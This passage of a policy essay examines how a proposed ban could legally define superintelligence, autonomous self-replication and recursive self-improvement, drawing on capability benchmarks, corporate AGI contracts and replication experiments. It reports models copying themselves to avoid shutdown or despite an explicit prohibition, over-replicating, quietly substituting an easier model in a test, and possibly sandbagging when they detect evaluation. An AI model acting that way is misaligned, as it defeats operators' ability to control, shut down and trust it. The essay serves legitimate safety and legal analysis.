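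*D* is the list of domains, and *w<sub>d</sub>* is the weight of each domain, with all weights adding up to 1. *s<sub>d</sub>* is the score in a domain, *H* is the human used for comparison, and *c* and *c′* are the conditions under which the machine and the human work. The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the machine wins with probability at least ρ (rho), and 0 otherwise. The machine is illegal if the weights of the domains it wins add up to more than θ (theta).

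The sponsors changed "at least as good as" to "better than" inside the brackets when they dropped "match or". They set θ at one half by writing "most", assuming every domain has the same weight. They left the rest of the formula open.

The choice of *H* probably makes the biggest difference. A typical adult cannot write software, read Japanese or interpret an X-ray, so by that standard a model of modest ability beats "humans" at all three. The same model may lose every time to a working programmer, a Japanese novelist and a radiologist. "Human performance" could also mean what people achieve in groups, such as designing a modern jet engine, which companies do regularly but no individual can do alone.

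The list of domains is nearly as important, because whoever writes it can decide the case. Mathematics could be one domain, or algebra, geometry, statistics and a dozen others could each be one. A prosecutor who wanted to show that a model was ahead in most domains would split up the subjects in which AI is strong and combine those in which it is weak, and the defence would do the opposite. The word "cognitive" presumably excludes plumbing, although diagnosing a leak requires reasoning.

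The success rate required of a model can greatly change its measured capability. METR measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In August 2025, it estimated that length for GPT-5 at a little over two hours with a 50% success rate, and less than half an hour with an 80% success rate. GPT-5 could therefore do "an hour's work" by the first measure but not the second.

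Any comparison with human performance also depends on the tools, time and money the human is allowed. If the human may use AI tools, hardly any system will exceed human performance by much, however capable it is, because a person with access to Astra can do much of what Astra does. A good deal of ordinary software already far exceeds what a human can do with only a pencil. Time and money can also point to different conclusions, since a model may solve a problem in an hour for several thousand dollars when a specialist would take a week and charge less.

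### Two attempts to fill them

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposes a scale that compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

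Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance. They classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Emerging. They reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is both general and Superhuman, which sets about the strictest possible standard for which humans a system must outperform.

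Morris and colleagues answer the other questions only in part. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and it reaches a level by performing at that level on most of them. But they leave the list of tasks to a future benchmark, and they leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools. On their scale, a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" could be anywhere from a little above Competent to Superhuman.

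*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and a large group of co-authors, goes further. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws its ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. The domains, worth 10 points each, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

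GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not learn something in one session and recall it weeks later. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide a gap like this. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

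"A Definition of AGI" lists speed as one of its ten domains. It does not count looking facts up with a search tool, or putting a huge amount of text into the prompt, as having a memory, because it treats these as workarounds that hide a weakness.

This is a much better starting point for a drafter than "most domains", but it measures the wrong thing for a ban. It compares a system with one well-educated adult, so it can show at most that the system has reached human level. For superintelligence, the same paper uses Bostrom's definition instead. Weighting the ten domains equally is also a choice. Three of them concern memory, while the ability to break into computers, which worries legislators a great deal, has no domain of its own.

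The total could also mislead a court. GPT-5's 57% could be read as "most", but the model got full marks, meaning it fully matched an educated adult, in only two of the ten domains. Whether a court found that the model had passed the halfway mark would therefore depend on whether it added up points or counted domains with full marks.

### GPT-6 Astra under several readings

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If we treat the benchmark's puzzle games as a test of one domain, learning an unfamiliar task, the question is whether Astra's performance there counts towards the ban.

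The score compares the number of moves a model takes with a human baseline. A player who matches the baseline's efficiency in every game gets 100%, so the benchmark can show that a model has caught up with people but not that it has passed them.

| Reading | What the result shows | Does this domain count towards a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed", Provider Adapter | 99.9%, practically equal to the human baseline | Yes |
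| "Match or exceed", standard harness | 62.7%, clearly below the baseline | No |
| "Exceeds", either harness | The benchmark cannot show more than equality | No |
| "Exceeds", with a slower human as the comparison | Either score could be above that person's | Perhaps |

The last reading could be correct. If the baseline came from one of the quickest first-time players, an ordinary person who took more moves would also score below 100%, and possibly below 62.7%. If the ordinary person scored below 62.7%, Astra would outperform them even in the harness where it looked weak.

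One domain can decide the case. Suppose a court settled on nine domains, read "a broad range" as at least five, and found that Astra matched people in four and fell short in four. The ninth would be learning an unfamiliar task. Astra would be an artificial superintelligence with the Provider Adapter, and its makers could face prison, but it would be legal with the standard harness.

Whether Astra as a whole qualifies as superintelligent depends just as much on which humans it is compared with. It probably outperforms a typical adult working alone at a computer in most domains that can be tested on a screen. For example, Simon Willison lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, while most adults could not exploit a single software flaw. The published results come nowhere near showing that Astra beats the best specialist in each field most of the time. It would have to beat all of those specialists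 to be Superhuman on DeepMind's scale.

Astra would presumably do better than GPT-5 did on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, but its memory would be hard to assess. Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses help a model retain what it has learnt. Astra has a memory of sorts if that help counts as part of the system, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it a workaround, which would leave Astra with the same memory gap as GPT-5.

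Each of these readings is defensible. Someone who thinks the bill should cover Astra can argue that "human" naturally means a typical adult, and someone who thinks it shouldn't can reply that it is strange to call a system a "superintelligence" if it performs worse than a good radiologist. The 23 September wording makes it harder to argue that the bill covers Astra than the earlier summary did, but it leaves the court to decide which humans to compare Astra with, and that decision matters more.

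### Sufficient capability to disempower humanity

The disempowerment test avoids much of this difficulty. A system able to overthrow governments is dangerous whether or not it outperforms people at unrelated tasks, so nobody has to count the domains in which it does. This test is also closer than the cognitive one to what the bill's supporters fear.

The ability to disempower humanity is also much harder to prove than the ability to solve a puzzle. A model can safely solve a puzzle in a benchmark test, but a full demonstration that it could disempower humanity would be the disaster the law is meant to prevent. A system that never attempts this may still be able to do it.

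Testers can measure parts of the ability, such as whether a model can break into computers, persuade people, plan over long periods or keep copies of itself running. But it isn't clear how these parts combine. A model with a perfect score on an intrusion benchmark may still be unable to keep control of a power grid for a week while engineers try to take it back. A model that is only fairly good at each part might also combine them to do something that none of the separate tests suggested.

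A simulation could test the combination without hurting anyone. However, a simulated country is only as accurate as its designers' guesses about how an army, a bank or the public would respond. Making the simulation more realistic, with working software and real people to persuade, raises the chance that something escapes from it. A model might also detect the simulation and deliberately perform below its ability, which is known as sandbagging.

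Treating this as a property of the system is also a problem because it may depend on the system's surroundings. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions work this way. A key has the power to open a door only while the door has the right lock, and it loses that power when a locksmith changes the lock, though the key stays the same. The power to overthrow a government is similar. A model might have it while hospitals, banks and the army run badly protected software, and lose it after a few years of repairs. If a defence ministry then connected the model to command systems, the model might regain that power, and the ministry would have created a superintelligence under the bill's definition without changing the model's weights.

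A system could meet a definition based only on destructive capability without being intelligent. An automatic launch program connected to enough nuclear missiles could destroy humanity by following a short list of rules. The summary of 3 September excludes such a program because it requires the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment, and the program can't plan. The release of 23 September requires only "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". This may just be a shortened version of the bill's text, since the Los Angeles Times describes the bill as covering systems that could both plan and carry out such an act. The longer wording is better because it ties the danger to the system's own reasoning rather than to what someone has connected it to.

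Both versions give overthrowing the US government as an example of disempowering humanity. That makes the test easier to meet than its name suggests, and perhaps easier to argue about in court, because there are experts on coups and on the government's computer networks. The outcome would still depend on their opinions about something that has never happened.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft have already tried to make legal rights depend on a similar term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition narrows the domains to paid work, but like the release of 23 September, it uses the word "most" and doesn't specify which humans. When Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor in 2019, its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached.

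This gave whoever applied the definition a great deal of power. By declaring AGI, the board could cut off Microsoft's access to new technology, which Microsoft had reason to resist. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had later adopted a more measurable test, in a 2023 agreement that tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. Accountants can measure profit, but the test apparently concerned the ability to generate it, so the companies could still have disagreed about how much a system would earn.

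In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first, which removed much of the reason to dispute the date. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever was earlier. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before the panel verified AGI, its models would be subject to limits on the number of computing operations.

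A further amendment in April 2026 dropped the AGI test. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of how its technology progresses, subject to a cap on the total. With this change, fixed dates and sums of money had replaced nearly all the contract terms that depended on the word "AGI".

Over seven years, the two companies changed the contract's test from a capability to a profit figure, then to the judgment of an expert panel, and finally to a fixed date. This is only limited evidence that a capability is hard to define in law, because OpenAI was restructuring and wanted to raise money, which gave both companies other reasons to simplify the contract. Still, both were rich and had excellent lawyers, and one had built the systems in question. A legislature could not copy the fixed date, because Congress can't choose when superintelligence will arrive. A statute could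 most plausibly borrow the panel, since experts could rule on a particular system before anyone faced a charge.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it, so at least one party to their contract wanted to raise the question. Under a criminal prohibition, however, a developer, its investors and its customers would all want the system to be judged below the prohibited level.

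### Musk v. OpenAI

In February 2024, Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, asked a California state court to decide what counts as AGI. His lawsuit claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Part of his evidence was a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which said that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system.

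Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 without getting a ruling. He then brought a new case in federal court, which went to trial in spring 2026 on claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether others had unfairly profited from it. The judge accepted the jury's finding that he had sued too late, and neither case required a court to define AGI.

The pleadings suggest what such a trial would look like. Musk cited a statement by expert researchers that included the words "early" and "incomplete", and each side would have stressed a different part of it. DeepMind's scale, which lists the ChatGPT of the time as "Emerging AGI", would have helped Musk, while the 27% that Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 would have helped OpenAI. A jury would have been choosing mainly between definitions, since the two sides might have largely agreed on what GPT-4 could do.

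### The federal government's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, six days after the release of Sanders and Casar's bill, President Trump signed an executive order that gives superintelligence a different legal meaning from the one they proposed. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as everything that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence.

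That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters and programs that suggest films. Both count as Super Intelligence under the order's wording, although few people would want their makers imprisoned.

The confusion had begun a week earlier, when Trump promised in a UN speech to encourage superintelligence. He also said that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Casar replied that experts were warning about superintelligence and the President wanted to encourage it. According to Common Dreams, Trump was plainly unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. If so, he and Casar were arguing about different things. The next day Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the Security Council that the future depended on nations that "adopt superintelligence"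 and companies that build it, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense of the word doesn't exist, so no country could adopt it.

Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the order does not change what any statute covers. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not law. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, courts would use the bill's own definition of artificial superintelligence. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that a statute's explicit definition of a word prevails over its ordinary meaning.

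But a term's ordinary meaning can still matter when its statutory definition is very broad. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a law on chemical weapons against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. Her chemicals fit the statutory definition, but the Court read the law more narrowly, partly because no ordinary speaker would call them a chemical weapon. A developer charged over a model like Astra could similarly argue that nobody would ordinarily call a system superintelligence if it loses to a good specialist. That argument gets weaker if the government spends years calling every AI system Super Intelligence and the public does the same.

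The renaming could also make a company's statements to investors useless as evidence of intent. After the midterm elections, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) says that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If such a rule survived, even a company that sells film recommendations would have to tell its shareholders that it was investing in super intelligence, so the same statement in OpenAI's filings would not show what OpenAI meant to build.

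The order also gives the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, along with any changes to existing laws that mention AI. According to Hindustan Times' text of the order, the definition should reflect the capabilities of today's frontier systems. If Congress adopts one, federal law might use "Super Intelligence" for technology that the government promotes and "artificial superintelligence" for technology that it punishes people for making. Sanders and Casar could most simply avoid this confusion by choosing another name for what they want to ban, since the definition determines what the ban covers whatever the name.

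## Autonomous self-replication as a legal term

Autonomous self-replication means that an AI system copies itself and keeps the copies running without human help. People worry about it mainly because it would make a system hard to switch off. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one computer would not be enough if the system had already started copies elsewhere. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 made self-replication one of their red lines, and *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a House bill that would fund ways to detect and prevent it. Sanders and Casar's summary lists a related ability, subverting shutdown commands, but does not mention copying.

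Autonomous self-replication looks like a more promising statutory term than superintelligence, because copying is an event that can be identified without comparing a machine with a person. But researchers have used the term for different things. In December 2024 one team announced that AI could already self-replicate, while leading companies were reporting that their models were not close to doing so.

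### The parts of the capability

RepliBench, a benchmark described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, divides the capability into four parts. The system has to obtain computing power, for example by renting a server, which requires money and often an identity check. It has to obtain a copy of its own weights. It has to install the weights and the scaffold on the new machine and start them. Then it has to keep the copy running when a bill is due, the machine restarts or somebody tries to remove it.

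The legal definition of self-replication has to require a running copy, since weights on a disk do nothing by themselves. It also has to require that the copy persist, or the ban will cover copies that anyone could turn off in a minute. It is hard to say how long a copy must last. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, defines levels of replication and persistence, but a legislature would still have to decide which level is criminal.

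Obtaining computing power should probably not be an element of the offence. Many agents already have access to more than one machine because their users find that convenient, so a system could copy itself without buying or stealing anything.

A ban on systems "able to copy themselves" could cover a weak open model and miss a much stronger closed one, because a model needs its weights to copy itself. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and customers can only send requests to the models. Whether such a model can copy itself depends heavily on how well the company guards the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an openly published model, and so can the model itself if it has internet access.

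A closed model might also install somebody else's open model and set it to work, which is not literally self-replication. The Beijing statement partly covers this, because its red line includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The red line would not cover a strong model that installed a weaker one.

### What RepliBench shows

RepliBench contains 20 evaluations, and the institute has tracked 11 of them over time. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

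All of this happened in controlled settings, on simplified versions of the real tasks. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there, which are the abilities that matter most to a ban.

The 60% figure is also not the chance that a model could replicate. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the parts were independent, its chance of completing all of them in one attempt would be

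$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. The real parts aren't independent, and a system can often try again after a failure, so this is only an illustration. But a prosecutor who told a jury that a model "scored 60% on self-replication" would be misleading them.

### The Fudan experiments and the opposite verdict

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already replicate itself without human help. They tested two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model a scaffold with access to a command line, told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device", and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials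 and the Qwen system in nine.

Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested a larger group of 32 models, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the smallest of those 11 had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and could run on a personal computer. This time each system had to copy itself into a separate container, an isolated environment that works much like another computer, on the same physical server, and the researchers supplied the login details. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and replied to a greeting.

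OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on sets of smaller tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. One of OpenAI's tasks was to set up a server running Mistral 7B, a small open model made by another company. In several runs, OpenAI's o1 quietly used an easier model instead, and OpenAI did not count those runs as passes.

The two sides were looking for different things. Pan and colleagues tested whether a system could copy itself onto a device it already had access to, and they treated obtaining resources as a separate capability. In OpenAI's framework at the time, a model could reach the highest risk level by being able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. A model could therefore pass every Fudan trial without being able to earn money or keep running for a week on the open internet.

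Pan and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the companies' testers did not get the best performance out of their models. That may well be part of it. The Fudan models ranked below o1 on public leaderboards, so it would be strange if o1 lacked the skill to do what they did. But completing Fudan's task, even with better elicitation, would not have met OpenAI's definition.

The UK AI Security Institute's report adds a further condition by defining self-replication as making new copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". This would exclude Fudan's main trials, because the researchers told the systems to copy themselves. Elsewhere the institute describes copies that can replicate across the internet and does not mention prompting. The difference could decide a case, because the institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. A developer charged in 2025 under the definition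 that excludes prompted copying would therefore have had a good defence, though testers cannot rule out that a model hid what it could do.

### Results from 2026

The Fudan systems already had permission to use the machines they copied themselves to. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) tested whether a model could break into another machine and then set up a working copy of itself there, in one continuous run. The paper came from Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

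Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). Opus 4 got into the target machine every time but usually failed to transfer the weights.

However, neither Claude model copied itself. Both are closed and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy an open Qwen model. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it started from a single prompt in Canada and produced a chain of copies on machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. If a statute says "itself" and courts read the word strictly, Qwen3.6-27B has the prohibited capability but Opus 4.6 doesn't.

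These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures would lower the result for Opus 4.6 to 72% and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%. A law about capability should probably use the higher figures, because a model that refuses a task doesn't lose the ability to do it.

The task was also much easier than it would be in the real world. The researchers gave the target machines a deliberate weakness, no other defences, and the expensive chips that large models need, and they told the model where to find the machines. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the internet would be the main obstacle. The outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mostly saw the study as a sign of where hacking tools are heading, rather than of AI escaping on its own.

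As models have got better at autonomous replication, companies have given it less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but has since dropped it. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. A legislature that wanted to borrow a replication threshold from the companies would have to use an old version of their policies.

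### Draft wording and hard cases

A statute could forbid any AI system that is "able to make a working copy of itself without human help" (the ability wording), or it could forbid making or running such a copy "without the permission of the system's operator and of the owner of the computer" (the permission wording). The two wordings give very different results in ordinary situations.

| Case | Ability wording | Permission wording |
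|---|---|---|
| An agent starts sub-agents on its maker's servers | Forbidden if a sub-agent counts as a copy | Legal |
| A data centre automatically starts more copies of a model when demand rises | Forbidden if the scaling software is part of the system | Legal up to the operator's limit |
| An owner tells a model to install itself on the owner's second machine | Forbidden | Legal |
| A conventional computer worm spreads between machines | Legal unless the worm counts as AI | Same, but existing computer-crime law applies |

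Sub-agents are a routine way to split up a large job. They often share one set of weights already running on a server, so starting one is more like opening another conversation than making another model. Pan and colleagues' definition would exclude most of them because it requires a copy that keeps running when the original stops. But a busy service may load the weights onto another machine to handle extra work, which does create a second copy.

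Automatic scaling normally involves no decision by the model. A separate program watches the traffic and starts or stops copies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put the model in charge of this instead. They asked models to keep a service responding quickly while demand changed, without telling them to replicate, and counted it as self-replication when a model used an ordinary command to start more copies of its own service. They also measured how often a model made more copies than it needed:

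$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\,[\,n_t > N_{\text{req}}\,]$$

OR is the overuse rate, *T* is the number of trials, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of copies the model made in trial *t*, and *N*<sub>req</sub> is the number the task required. The rate is the share of trials in which the model made more copies than the task required.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both replicated in all ten trials, so a pure capability test would give them the same result. Claude made two copies each time, never more than the task required, and a data centre operator would be happy with that. Qwen made more than six copies on average and exceeded the requirement every time, which would alarm the operator.

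A statute would naturally replace *N*<sub>req</sub> with the number of copies the operator permitted, which can reverse the models' ranking. In a variation of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues forbade the models to consume the cluster's resources while still asking them to fix the overload. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had shown no overuse, copied itself in every trial. Because the instructions conflicted, a defence lawyer could argue that the task implied permission, but an explicit prohibition should normally prevail.

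Fudan tested roughly the case of the owner with a second machine, and administrators do much the same whenever they move software to a new server. If the second machine belongs to a stranger, the owner is using the model to commit a computer crime, which is why the permission wording requires consent from both sides. Cases with vaguer instructions are harder to classify. In one Fudan trial, the researchers asked a system to keep itself running through an upgrade that would shut it down, and it copied itself to another server although nobody had mentioned copying. The operator had asked the system to stay running, but perhaps not to copy itself to do so.

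A conventional worm spreads to other people's machines, runs there and resists removal, which is nearly everything people fear from a self-replicating AI. A statute that defines AI very broadly might even cover a worm that chooses its next target, so a drafter should require the copy to include a model. Pan and colleagues distinguish self-replication from a worm that sends requests to a commercial model over the internet. Such a worm doesn't copy the model's weights, and the provider can cut off its access by closing the account.

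American courts have dealt with computer worms for decades without defining replication. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris released a worm that spread much faster than he had expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had intentionally accessed computers without authorisation. It did not require proof that he had meant to cause the damage.

Permission separates the alarming cases from the routine ones in nearly all these examples. International statements on AI recognise this too, but their wording differs. The Beijing scientists' statement demands both human approval and assistance, so read literally it forbids automatic scaling, which a human has approved but does not assist. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 wrote of replication "without explicit human approval or permission", which is better because it does not require assistance.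 A drafter should add that permission can be given in advance, since an engineer who sets a limit of 50 copies will not approve each one.

A definition that exempts copying done with permission can also exempt too much. A company could approve copying across thousands of rented servers, with every cloud provider's consent, and then find that it could not stop the copies. The exemption would therefore need to require that the operator can still shut down every copy.

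### Whether a court would find it easier

A court would find "autonomous self-replication" easier to apply than "superintelligence". It would not have to choose a human for comparison, list the domains of thought or decide what "most" means. An expert can check whether a copy is running on somebody's machine, and transferring a large set of weights tends to leave records. Judges also have long experience of deciding whether someone had permission to use a computer. Testers can try out the capability on an isolated network, but they could not safely test an ability to overthrow a government by staging an overthrow.

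Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2024 that self-replication is "relatively easy to define and check for algorithmically", at least for simple attempts. He wanted to forbid even failed attempts, because an attempt shows unacceptable intent. His proposed rule covers behaviour, and most of the advantages for a court come from judging behaviour. A statute that bans the ability itself, by contrast, cannot depend on whether the replication was permitted, because permission is not a property of a model's weights. A ban on the ability to hack would have to leave out the word "unauthorized" for the same reason.

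The remaining ability, to transfer files, install software and start a program, is useful for many ordinary jobs. A ban on it would have covered openly published models from 2024 that people have already downloaded and the government cannot practically recall. A definition that also required long-term survival on the open internet would exclude those models, but a court would then need evidence that no laboratory can safely collect in full. The ability is probably more useful as a reason to require stronger protection of a model's weights, with the criminal penalty reserved for people who release unauthorised copies.

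## Recursive self-improvement as a legal term

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones that then do the same, happens across a whole organisation, so it is harder for an investigator to find than a copy of a model running on somebody's server. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, in which no single AI has to rewrite itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the automation of AI research, also treats it as a change in a company's staff, and expects the "workforces" of the leading laboratories to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI.

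Suppose Anthropic uses a model to design experiments, run them and help train its next model, while a bank uses the same model to answer questions about mortgages. Only Anthropic's copy is part of a loop, in which Anthropic gives the model chips, data and permission to work on training, then uses the improved model for the next round. The weights are identical, so a tester who examined them could find only that the model is good at AI research, which is largely skill at programming and running experiments. The Sanders–Casar bill includes automating research as a precursor trait, so it would forbid that skill at the bank as well as at the laboratory. A law against the loop would have to describe what an organisation does with a model.

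People who use the term also disagree about how strong the feedback loop has to be. A research note from METR (2026) finds that they agree only that a model's capabilities must feed back into improving models. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback. Others require growth that keeps getting faster or happens without human involvement. Casar belongs with the strictest group, at least in his remarks to reporters. He said the September bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input".

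The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, under which a technology need only contribute to its own improvement, would be useless in a statute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any technology does this. Engineers, for example, have used computers to design better computers for decades.

### From code completion to a closed loop

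Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Over the next two years they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. In a later stage, an AI would choose the experiments as well as program them, and a person would review the results. The last stage is what Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement, in which systems can fully build their own successors.

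By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and research systems. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share was below 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Lines merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. But the company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

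OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

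A statute that drew the line at code completion would forbid tools that most software companies use, and one that waited until no people were involved would probably come too late. The plausible line is somewhere in AI-led research, but that stage has no obvious boundary within it. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and its work presumably didn't change in kind on any single day. A drafter therefore has to choose what to measure and set a numerical threshold.

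### The laboratories' thresholds

The closest existing definitions are in AI companies' safety frameworks, voluntary policies in which a developer names the capabilities that would make it add safeguards or stop. These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives the thresholds for AI research from their 2025 versions.

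| Company | Threshold based on doing researchers' work | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year |
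| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI development much faster than its historical rate, with a doubling given as an example |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 but still checks for a doubling.

All three companies use both AI's ability to replace people and a measure of research speed, so a legislature that borrowed from them would have some industry support. But their speed thresholds differ. A threefold speedup in research would exceed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but fall well short of OpenAI's. Their baselines also differ, and the period before 2024 becomes harder to use as a comparison every year.

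The thresholds for doing researchers' work are ambiguous in ways that a defence lawyer could exploit. "Any team" at Google could mean at least one team or every team. An entry-level researcher's job also changes once AI can do most of it, because the company will give new staff different work. If the threshold changes with the job, AI may never reach it. A company can tolerate these problems in its own policy because its managers can decide what they meant, but in a criminal case a court would have to decide.

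### Measuring the share of work done by AI

A statute could limit the share of a developer's research that AI performs, which might be measured by the share of merged code that AI writes or the share of projects that it leads. Only the developer has the records, so it would have to do the counting, and a government auditor could check a sample.

Under a 50% limit, Anthropic in mid-2026 would be breaking the law if the statute counted code, but would be well within the limit if it counted projects led by Claude. Neither figure measures how much AI contributed to progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that picks only the low-hanging fruit. The robot may pick most of the fruit, but people still have to climb for the rest.

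The gap can be large. Suppose a project has 100 tasks, of which 80 would take a person an hour each and 20 would take ten hours each. If AI does the 80 short ones, it has done 80% of the tasks but only 29% of the work (80 of 280 hours). Even if it finishes them instantly, people still need 200 hours for the rest, so the project gets done only 1.4 times as fast. Something like this could explain how Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code without doubling the pace of the company's research.

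The test would be easy to evade. A company near the limit could have employees retype AI-written code, or hire people to write unneeded code. It could also move AI-led projects from "research" to "product development" in its accounts. The rating of who "led" a project is even more subjective. If a company may use its own model to make that rating, as Anthropic did, the output of its own product would be part of the evidence on whether it has committed a crime.

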